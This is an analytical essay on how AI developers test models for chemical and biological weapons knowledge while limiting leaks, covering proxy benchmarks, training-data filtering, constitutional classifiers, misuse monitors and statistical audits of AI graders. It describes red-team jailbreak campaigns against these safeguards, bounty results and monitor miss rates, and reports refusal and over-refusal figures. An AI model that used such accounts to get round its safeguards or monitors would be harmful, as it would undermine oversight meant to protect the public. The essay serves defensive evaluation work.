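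A developer can estimate the expected harm from leaks by multiplying each person's chance of leaking, *p*, by the harm the leak would do, then adding up the results. Suppose that a leak from an OpenAI participant does one unit of harm and a leak from an Amazon grader does ten. With *p* at one in a thousand, the expected harm is 0.1 units from the 100 participants and 0.67 from the 67 graders, even though a leak from the graders is less likely. These units are invented, but they show why a developer that considers only the number of people in each group can protect the wrong one. The developer might also give the graders a lower *p*, since they have careers to lose and many have handled sensitive material before.

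Independence is the least realistic assumption. If everybody's work is on one server, an intruder can take all of it without any participant doing anything wrong. Call the chance of such a break-in *q*. The chance of at least one leak then becomes:

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *q* at 5% and *p* at one in a thousand, 100 people give a total risk of about 14%. Cutting the study to two people lowers this only to about 5%, because someone could still break into the server. A break-in would also expose much more than one participant could reveal. Amazon uploaded its plans to an online platform for the experts to score. If the scores are stored alongside the plans, a thief could sort the plans by how likely the experts thought each one was to succeed. The Paraphrase Project's record of missed sequences poses the same risk.

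### What leaks at data-labeling firms say about *p*

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon reports whether anyone leaked anything, and no one has published an estimate of *p* for people who test models on weapons. The nearest evidence comes from firms that hire contractors to write and label training data for AI developers. Several of these firms have exposed their clients' material.

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest of these firms, had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs (summarized in Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents. Anyone with the link could open them, and anyone could edit some of them. The documents included confidential instruction manuals for Google's chatbot, audio clips for Meta, 700 conversation prompts for xAI, and lists of contractors'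 email addresses with notes on who was suspected of cheating. Ticong describes nothing hazardous in the documents. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

The other large case was a theft. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data.

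The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) points out that Mercor worked for several competing AI developers at once, so a single breach could expose all their secrets. Meta suspended its projects with Mercor, while OpenAI began an investigation but kept working with the firm.

It isn't clear how much of the developers' own material the thieves got. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the exposure. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it is unknown how much labeled data was taken, as opposed to information about the contractors. None of these accounts mentions CBRN material, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody outside Mercor can rule out its theft while the contents of the stolen files are unknown.

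Contractors have sued Mercor over the breach. According to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), the exposed data included screenshots of the contractors' computers. Firms record screens to check that people are working and following the rules. If the work involves hazardous text, each screenshot of it is another copy, stored where the worker can't see or delete it. OpenAI had a proctor watch the biologists' screens in person, which can be done without making a copy.

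There is less evidence about individuals who leak on purpose, which is what *p* is mainly meant to measure. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports the allegation that the former employee downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal account while in contact with Mercor. The allegation concerns business strategy rather than anything dangerous.

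In another case, the magazine Inc. obtained labeling firm Surge AI's safety guidelines, which told contractors how a chatbot should handle subjects such as violence and crime. Futurism reports the firm's reply that the document was several years old and only for internal research, but does not explain how Inc. got it. Such guidelines contain no weapons knowledge, though they show what a reviewer would let through.

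Losing clients' data doesn't seem to ruin a labeling firm either. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

These cases are better evidence about *q* than about *p*. Scale AI's documents were open because of how the firm ran its projects, and Mercor's files were stolen through its software. Neither exposure depended on a contractor deciding to talk. We also can't estimate a rate from them, because firms that keep their secrets don't make the news and most labeling work has much weaker security than a room where staff take away the phones.

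Even if none of OpenAI's 100 participants has ever leaked anything, *p* could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, which is thirty times the value assumed above. To show that *p* was below one in a thousand, a developer would need about 3,000 people and some way of knowing that none of them had leaked anything.

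## Benchmarks built from harmless stand-ins

A developer that can't prove its testers will keep secrets can try to design a test that contains no sensitive information. The usual way is to ask proxy questions, which are harmless but whose answers should track dangerous knowledge. A model that gets most of them right probably has dangerous knowledge too, and nobody has to write that knowledge down to find out. The best-known test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which was released publicly in 2024.

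### How WMDP's makers chose their questions

When Li, Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), developers mostly tested their models for weapons knowledge in private. The team objected that these tests covered only a few routes to a weapon and that outside researchers couldn't use them to measure or reduce the danger. It brought together academics and technical consultants in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, who began by writing a threat description for each field.

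The experts then wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The questions cover precursors (work that comes before the dangerous step), neighbors (knowledge from the same topic that stops short of its most sensitive part), and components (single parts of something harmful).

Suppose a magicians' club wants to know whether a chatbot can explain the club president's best trick, in which a live goat disappears from the stage. The club can't put the secret in the test, so it asks about related things: how stage mirrors hide an empty space (a precursor), how a Victorian performer made a rabbit vanish, which any library book on the subject explains (a neighbor), and what keeps a goat quiet for ten minutes (a component). A chatbot that fails all three questions is unlikely to know how the trick works, but one that passes might know the trick or might just have read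 a lot about mirrors, rabbits and goats.

Before the club publishes the test, the president looks through it and strikes out the question about the quiet goat, because the audience could learn from it that the goat never leaves the stage.

WMDP's makers did much the same, dropping any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. Outside lawyers then helped check the set against US export-control law, which covers technical information as well as goods. The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, listed 4,157 questions. The revised set has 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 a question.

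In this arrangement, a small group of experts handles the sensitive questions once, so nobody who runs the test afterwards has to handle them. An uplift study, by contrast, needs new participants each time a developer repeats it.

The experts had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and Li and colleagues used these to check whether the harmless questions were a fair substitute. They applied "unlearning", a kind of training meant to erase particular knowledge, to a small open model. The model's score on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. It scored about the same on the 122 withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

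That check was sensible but limited. It tested one small model before and after unlearning, and with only 122 questions, each score has a margin of error of plus or minus eight or nine points. The withheld questions were also multiple-choice questions from the same project. The result therefore suggests that scores on the public questions track scores on more sensitive questions of the same type, which is easier than tracking whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The unlearning also erased a good deal of introductory virology and computer security, which suggests that the stand-ins are close to ordinary teaching material.

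### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, which comes closer to laboratory work. SecureBio thought exam-style questions didn't test troubleshooting, which virologists learn largely from experience and from each other. Each VCT question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

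SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, partly by talking to them at a conference. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio threw out any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

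The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm, and others closely related to them. SecureBio left out a small amount of virology it judged too hazardous, and notes that researchers use every technique in the test daily for beneficial work. The questions are therefore also stand-ins, though they are closer to hazardous material than most of WMDP's.

For comparison, expert virologists answered questions chosen to match their own specialties, and averaged only 22.1%. The scoring explains some of this. In the recommended format, a question lists several statements and the answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. If there were six statements and an expert judged each one correctly 80% of the time, the expert would get 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the questions right. (Six is an invented number, and the sum assumes that mistakes are independent.)

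OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025, better than 94% of the virologists. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newer model about 61%, against 21.6% for the experts. The newer model scored about the same on VCT-v2, an updated version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts.

WMDP no longer separates the best models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that several models already matched or beat experts on its biology questions. A month later, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) called the benchmark largely saturated, meaning that the top scores had little room to rise.

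The two tests also differ in who can see them. SecureBio publishes VCT scores on a public dashboard but shares the questions selectively. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported results on versions of the test in spring 2025. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the text-only part for a model that anyone can download.

SecureBio's general rules for its tests forbid firms from training models on the questions. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in the files to detect leaks, and it shares some tasks with no one outside the organization. A model that does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones was probably trained on the shared ones. These measures guard against cheating at least as much as against terrorism. WMDP's questions have been public since 2024, so any developer could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident,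 and a high score may partly reflect memorization.

### What a high or low score can show

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, examined how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. They thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's makers designed it to help researchers remove knowledge from models rather than to measure laboratory skill. They considered the VCT much more informative. But they concluded that, in general, a low score on such tests is a good sign and a high score is "highly ambiguous".

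The WMDP paper had made nearly the same point. It says that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together into a sequence of steps.

Probability theory shows why saturation makes a high score even less useful. Suppose that every dangerous model passes the test, along with some of the harmless ones. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is then:

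P(dangerous | pass) = P(dangerous) / [P(dangerous) + P(pass | harmless) × P(harmless)]

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and all of the dangerous ones pass the test. If 20% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 36%, but if 95% of them pass, it raises the chance only to 10.5%. A failure would show that a model is harmless in both cases, but in the second case fewer than 5% of models would fail.

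High benchmark scores may not translate into practical help. In the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, AI models didn't help novices with the core tasks, although by then leading models had been beating the typical virologist on the VCT for more than a year. A common explanation was that novices lack hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the transcripts and found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice. A model that beats the experts with a score of 44% still gets more than half of the questions wrong, and a novice would struggle to notice the errors. The same analysis found that newer models gave more accurate advice.

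SecureBio accepts that the VCT doesn't measure danger directly. It also considered the objection that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask such detailed questions, and answered that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. It added that the test covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help. Reflection AI's report similarly treats the test as a measure of knowledge rather than of misuse from start to finish.

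Evaluators can also check a stand-in by testing the same model on more dangerous material and comparing the scores. SecureBio has a sister test to the VCT that covers pathogens a panel of experts considered especially worrying. When SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0% on the VCT and 64.7% on the sister test, beating every expert on both. The gap between the scores means little because the questions may differ in difficulty, but the VCT's ordinary virology questions at least didn't make the model look more knowledgeable than it was.

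More dangerous questions also cause a practical problem because models refuse to answer them. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the sister test, and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its corrected scores, so those models' results cover only the questions they answered. If a tester counted refusals as wrong answers instead, a knowledgeable model that refused often would get a low score, which would understate what it could tell someone who got past its refusals. Harmless questions largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.5, for example, refused none of the VCT.

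Stand-ins can be tasks as well as quiz questions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an outside test in which the model had to carry out a simulated laboratory project on three benign organisms. This is closer to what Ho and Berg wanted, though a simulation can't test hands-on laboratory skill.

### Teaching a filter with stand-ins

Developers can use stand-ins to build safeguards as well as to test models. In *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't put a classifier between such a model and its users, so the team tried to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering its training text.

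To teach a filter what to remove, the team used 24,453 documents associated with WMDP's biology questions as stand-ins for weapons material. An AI model drew up a list of key terms from them, and any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The team also trained a small classifier to check suspect documents, using examples that experts had labeled as stand-ins or as ordinary biology, along with general text that a model had labeled. A notice telling people to cover their coughs might contain two of the key terms, but the classifier would let it through.

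For the main body of training text, the team didn't use the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the total. It used the classifier only on a smaller final batch, and a stricter version of the filtering didn't use it at all. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

The team then trained models from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Filtering did not visibly harm general knowledge. When the filtered models had to produce an answer without seeing the options, they did no better than chance. They also resisted relearning the knowledge when the team trained them further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses could withstand.

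One kind of attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, part of a WMDP score measures test-taking skill.

A more serious limit is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had found it. This weakens the reassurance from a low score, which is the most useful thing about proxy questions. A model that fails every question from memory may still be able to help someone once it can search the web.

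The filter and the test also share a source, since the word list came from documents tied to WMDP and the test questions came from WMDP itself. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can remove what the stand-ins measure. Whether it also removes dangerous knowledge depends on how well the stand-ins track that knowledge, and the main direct evidence for this from WMDP's makers is the check with 122 questions.

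Stand-ins are less useful for testing a misuse classifier. Harmless questions can reveal its false alarms, but to find out what it misses, somebody has to write requests that a model should refuse. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) sorts the 542 prompts in its BioTIER benchmark by whether their topics should be restricted, available to verified researchers or available to everyone. The restricted prompts are presumably somewhat hazardous, but much less so than answers to them would be.

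### Rules for what to publish

WMDP published everything except its rejected questions, while SecureBio publishes VCT scores and is selective with the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes a general rule for such choices, similar in spirit to the tiered access to research data that Microsoft's team arranged. The Forum sorts information about a test by who should receive it:

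| Tier | Who receives it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Broad methods, models tested, example tasks with hazardous details removed, main results, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat descriptions, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for getting the best performance out of a model |
| Private | The developer, evaluators and relevant government bodies | Ways to exploit a particular model, specifics of training data, private sets of questions |

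The tier can change with the result. Developers would normally name the model they tested, but perhaps not if the test had found a serious weakness in it. They could share that weakness more widely once they had fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their techniques for improving a model's performance on a test, since a score means little if the testers hardly tried, but too few agreed to put these techniques in the public tier.

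While the Forum's tiers mainly cover what a developer may withhold, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from what a reader needs to know. The standard, written with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how people built and graded the test, how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well, the model's scores, the scores of humans or another comparison, and the developer's conclusions. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

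STREAM calls for an example question with the sensitive parts blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues provide a sample that hides the method but shows how long and detailed a good answer has to be and where the question ranks in difficulty. If even this would reveal too much, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report without losing points for the omission.

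A perfect STREAM score means only that the developer disclosed enough for someone else to judge whether the test was good and whether the model is safe.

### How much do outsiders need to see?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, a standard they had helped write, to three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

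Some of the missing details affected what readers could conclude from the scores. OpenAI had used a version of the VCT with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better than o1. When SecureBio ran both models in its stricter format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did disclose its format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one, but readers couldn't have known how much difference the format made. Google's report left out the virologists' scores, so readers couldn't see that its model had outscored the virologists.

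It's hard to see how an attacker could have used any of this. Ho and Berg also criticize Anthropic for leaving out details of its uplift study of Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic treated five times that baseline as a sign of significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, but the report didn't say whether scores could go above 100%. Ho and Berg accept that developers have good reasons to hide some things, but they don't think those reasons explain omissions like this one. They add that a company may prefer not to find or report a danger that would slow it down, and that outsiders can do little more than take its word.

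The harder disagreement is about details that could help an attacker. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so creates no hazard. Some of its experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous. They argued that the public relies on such a claim and that, if the claim is true, the results give an attacker little to exploit. This is a good argument for publishing how the testers questioned the model and what it scored, but a weaker one for publishing the threat description behind the test, which would be equally useful to an attacker whatever the model scored.

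When a model turns out to be dangerous, the Forum's brief allows researchers to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Outsiders may not need much proof of the danger, since a company has more reason to play it down than to exaggerate it (although a dangerous model is also impressive, which gives the company some reason to exaggerate). But outsiders would have to trust the company's safeguards, which matter most for dangerous models, while knowing less about those models than about safer ones.

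STREAM's independent statement is a compromise that lets only a few more people see the hazardous material. It works if the outside body is competent, has enough time and doesn't depend on the developer. But it can't replace a large readership, because the public can't catch what the outside body missed.

Ho and Berg could criticize WMDP's questions for resembling a quiz because they were able to read them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 also gave results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. According to Reed and colleagues, readers can't tell whether those questions ask for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. Readers therefore can't judge whether they are better than WMDP's.

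## Letting AI models write and grade the dangerous text

A developer needs actually dangerous requests and answers, often thousands of them, to find out what a misuse classifier misses. Anthropic and OpenAI now have AI models do much of the writing, labeling and grading, so fewer people see the text. But someone still has to check the models' work, usually by reading what they graded.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

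Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what its model may and may not help with. In the sample constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which covers chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic considers the allowed list essential because it keeps the classifier from blocking too many innocent questions.

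Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, trained to help but not to refuse, to write questions for every category and then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any examples where the first one refused anyway. Models also translate and reword the examples, disguise them in ways attackers are known to use, and devise new attacks. Anthropic mixes in harmless examples collected from outside contractors rather than from its users.

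When Anthropic asks a helpful-only model for a harmful answer, it already knows how to label the result, so no annotator has to read it. But the model may write confident nonsense, which the classifier then learns to block. This matters little in a filter, since nobody loses much when it blocks a useless answer about weapons, but it matters more in a grader.

Anthropic trains one classifier on the questions and another on the answers. The second has to decide while the model is still writing, so after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Let *y* be the label of the whole answer, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let *p*ₜ be the estimate after *t* tokens. For an answer of *T* tokens, the main part of the training reduces this error:

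−Σ [*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)], added up from *t* = 1 to *T*

The error is small when the estimates stay near 1 throughout a harmful answer and near 0 throughout a harmless one. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes a set threshold.

Each answer only needs to be labeled as a whole. If annotators had to mark the dangerous sentence in each answer, the resulting dataset would be more dangerous than a set of labeled answers, because the marks would show a thief which parts mattered.

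### Refusals, block rates and costs

Anthropic made its first prototype so cautious that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations in the sample. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the nuisance to chemists. Running the model also took 23.7% more computation. A version that covered all four CBRN fields had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

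The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), checks each answer together with its question. The earlier classifier judged answers alone, and some answers seem harmless until you know what the person asked. Human annotators have the same trouble with fragments. Red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design over 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one over 226,000, which is about half the rate. But these counts are so small that, if the two designs were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the new one's favor about a quarter of the time.

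Checking everything this way took 50% more compute than the old design, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first check. In the final system, this is a probe, a simple formula that picks up signs of harmful content in the guarded model's internal calculations. Anything suspicious goes to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything. If the old overhead of about 24% is a fair starting point, the new one would be around 1%.

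The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Expert attackers outside the bounty program did find such methods against an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How a model marks the answers

Anthropic tested its 2025 prototype with a bounty program. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, partly for their "demonstrated ethical judgment", and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten CBRN questions, which Anthropic had chosen so that the questions themselves revealed nothing dangerous. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

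Anthropic used AI models to judge the answers that red teamers submitted for a bounty. Helpful-only models first answered the ten questions, and a model then wrote a rubric for each question, listing the key points their answers had in common. A grader model counted how many of those points appeared in a red teamer's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only models' average, so if they averaged ten points, five were enough.

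None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six. The red teamers could revise a report once after hearing which of their answers had passed. *Constitutional Classifiers* points out that real attackers wouldn't get this feedback, since most of them couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. The feedback made the test harder for the classifier. People with no clearance also learned from it which of their dangerous answers were good, although they never saw the scores or the rubrics.

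Anthropic's staff evidently had to read some of the answers too. They investigated one report that seemed to have succeeded completely, and found that a fault had let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. They also compared high-scoring answers with what an unguarded model would have written, and concluded that many were substantially less helpful than their scores implied.

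### OpenAI's monitors for biological misuse

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags exchanges related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then sorts them using a list of biological threats that OpenAI drew up with outside experts. The list separates help with weapons from dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, and divides dual-use biology into high and low risk.

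OpenAI chose the source of its labels according to how hard the question was. To test the first stage, which only has to recognize biology, it used "synthetic" labels, presumably from a model. For the second stage, biology experts labeled every test example by hand and compared their standards. OpenAI filled this test with hard cases, including attacks that an earlier monitor had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples (its recall), and 64.7% of the examples it flagged were dangerous (its precision). OpenAI had accepted more false alarms to reduce misses.

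For GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI used examples from real traffic, from its investigators and from models, and had both subject experts and employees validate them. Recall was 94.8% for the whole monitoring system, 87.7% for users' prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers. If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when the monitor flags either part, and if the two kinds of miss were unrelated, the system would have missed only about 1.3% of the conversations it should have caught (0.123 × 0.103). It missed 5.2%, about four times as many, apparently because it tends to miss the prompt and the answer in the same conversations. Checking the answer as well as the prompt therefore adds less than it would if the misses were unrelated.

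These scores also depend on who decides which requests a model should refuse. When SecureBio ran its own BioTIER prompts on a safeguarded version of GPT-5.6, the system refused only 66.2% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the newer model refused 82.9%, while the share of benign requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. If a model doesn't refuse outright, a jury of models decides whether its answer contains anything substantial. SecureBio noted that the answers counted as failures vary a good deal in risk, so the remaining 17% could be mostly mild or could include something serious.

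### When a person steps in

In 2025, OpenAI combined automated systems with human reviewers who were experts in biological threats. By 2026, an account that exceeded a set risk threshold might go to a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to a person. OpenAI's descriptions of the system don't give the thresholds, but the company looks for signs of malicious intent and for repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy forbids.

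OpenAI tested the process on two days of red teamers' traffic. The process flagged every active red teamer for human review, and the staff banned them all. This suggests it can catch people who attack a model all day, but OpenAI expects a real attacker to spread the work over weeks or months, which a two-day test can't reproduce.

The reviewers see only a small part of the traffic, but it is the worst part. Testers also read a lot of dangerous text. For one test of GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who worked a total of about 380 hours and shared their discoveries in a Slack channel. Sharing them this way, the opposite of compartmentalization, probably helped the testers find more, but it also let each of them see what the other 18 had extracted. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters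 switched off.

NTI's *Risky Business* praised ChatGPT Agent's outside testing and detailed system card as an example for other developers. The card gives much less detail about how often OpenAI's graders agree with experts.

### Answers that sound dangerous and don't work

A grader who checks answers against a list of expected details can pass a wrong answer and fail a right one. Suppose the correct directions to a remote cottage mention a church, a bridge, a red barn and a left turn at the bridge. A grader with a list of these landmarks would give nearly full marks to directions that say to turn right at the bridge, even though that way leads to a quarry. The same grader would give no marks to correct directions that use a different road. A neighbor would spot both mistakes immediately.

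Anthropic's rubrics can go wrong in the same two ways. They measure how closely an answer resembles what an unguarded model would write, which is a sensible test of whether the classifier let something through but a poor test of whether the answer is true. In the reports with the highest scores, the errors mostly made scores too high. Red teamers had gained points with very long answers or with answers to a milder question than the one Anthropic had asked. *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that the rubrics may also have missed some useful answers. For later tests, Anthropic added a check that the answer addressed the original question.

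Another reason to expect dangerous-sounding mistakes is that getting past a classifier often involves making the model write unnaturally, which makes it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a standard set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. The drop in accuracy could be different on weapons questions. But an answer that gets the facts wrong can still use all the right vocabulary, and it would earn points on a rubric for doing so.

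Domain experts can judge whether a text would be useful in practice, as well as whether it breaks the rules. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 reported 46 possible ways past its safeguards. Most of the reports contained something that broke OpenAI's rules, but the company judged that only 3 contained anything specific enough to help someone make a weapon. A grader checking for broken rules would flag most of these reports, while one checking for practical help would flag about 7%. Seven experts who tried a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Experts in Amazon's study thought most of the chemical plans gave good instruction but expected nearly all of the plans to fail.

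Lay annotators are presumably worse placed to judge the text than any of these people. Without training in biology, they have to go by tone and vocabulary, much as the rubric does, so both are likely to overrate impressive-sounding answers that fail and underrate plainly worded ones that work.

Direct comparisons between an autograder and an expert are harder to interpret than they look. For its long questions about biological threats, OpenAI used an early reasoning model as the autograder, compared its marks with those of one trusted biosecurity expert, and revised the rubric and the grader in response. It gives no figure for how often the two agreed. With a single expert, it's also impossible to tell the grader's mistakes from the expert's. (In its 2024 study, two experts and an autograder had all checked the scores.)

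A bare percentage wouldn't settle the matter either. If 90% of answers are harmless, a grader that calls everything harmless will agree with the expert 90% of the time. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement two graders would reach if each assigned labels at random in their own proportions. For the grader that labels everything harmless, both are 90%, so kappa is zero.

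The GPT-5 tests include one small check of the rubrics. Participants on a red-teaming platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful reports, which fell into six types. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each type. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the rubrics had wrongly marked the other two as dangerous. That is an error rate of about 3%, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 12%.

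But that may be too favorable to the rubrics. OpenAI reports only that the monitor would have blocked the other 58, and the monitor could be overrating the same impressive-looking failures. The check also covered only reported successes, so it can't show how many of the other 28,000 or so attempts produced something dangerous that nobody reported. Missing a dangerous output is the more serious mistake.

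### Reading 200 answers out of 10,000

NNSA's experts could check the scores on the few hundred test prompts for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, but no group of experts will read every answer in a large test. They can instead read a random sample, for example 200 of 10,000 answers that a model has graded.

A sample of 200 is enough to measure a common error. If the experts disagree with the grader on 10 of the 200, its error rate is about 5%, and probably between 2% and 9%. If they find no errors, the upper limit by the rule of three is 3/200, or 1.5%, which still allows for up to 150 wrong grades among the 10,000.

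Rare errors are a different matter. Each answer has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so if there are *k* errors of some kind among the 10,000, the chance that the experts see at least one is approximately:

1 − 0.98ᵏ

| Errors among 10,000 answers | Chance that a sample of 200 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 18% |

Now suppose that 100 of the answers are really dangerous and the grader has passed 20 of those as harmless, so it misses a fifth of the dangerous answers. Two times out of three, the experts will read their 200 answers and find none of the misses, because nearly everything they read is harmless.

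The experts can find many more misses by mostly reading answers on which two graders disagree. Suppose the developer runs a second grader over all 10,000 answers, and it disagrees with the first on 300, including 12 of the 20 misses. If the experts read 150 of those 300 and 50 of the remaining 9,700, they should find about six misses on average instead of 0.4. The chance that they find none falls from 67% to well under 1%, for the same amount of reading.

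They then have to correct for the way they chose the sample. Without this correction, six misses in 200 answers would scale up to 300 misses in the whole set, fifteen times the true number. Each miss from the disagreements should count as two, because the experts read half of that group, and each miss from the rest should count as 194.

The other eight misses are on answers that both graders passed, and the 50 answers from that group have only about a 4% chance of including any of them. The method therefore works best with graders that make different mistakes. Two models trained on the same synthetic data may make the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes and the separate classifiers picked up different signals and worked better together than either did alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, cites earlier work in which a weak but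 trusted model, a stronger untrusted one and expensive human reviewers got better results together than any of them did alone.

Even an expert audit can't measure a grader's error rate precisely, because experts don't fully agree about dual-use biology, as OpenAI acknowledges. If two experts would label 5% of the answers differently, an audit by one of them can't establish that the grader's error rate is 1%. Having two experts read each answer would help, but it would double the number of people exposed to it.

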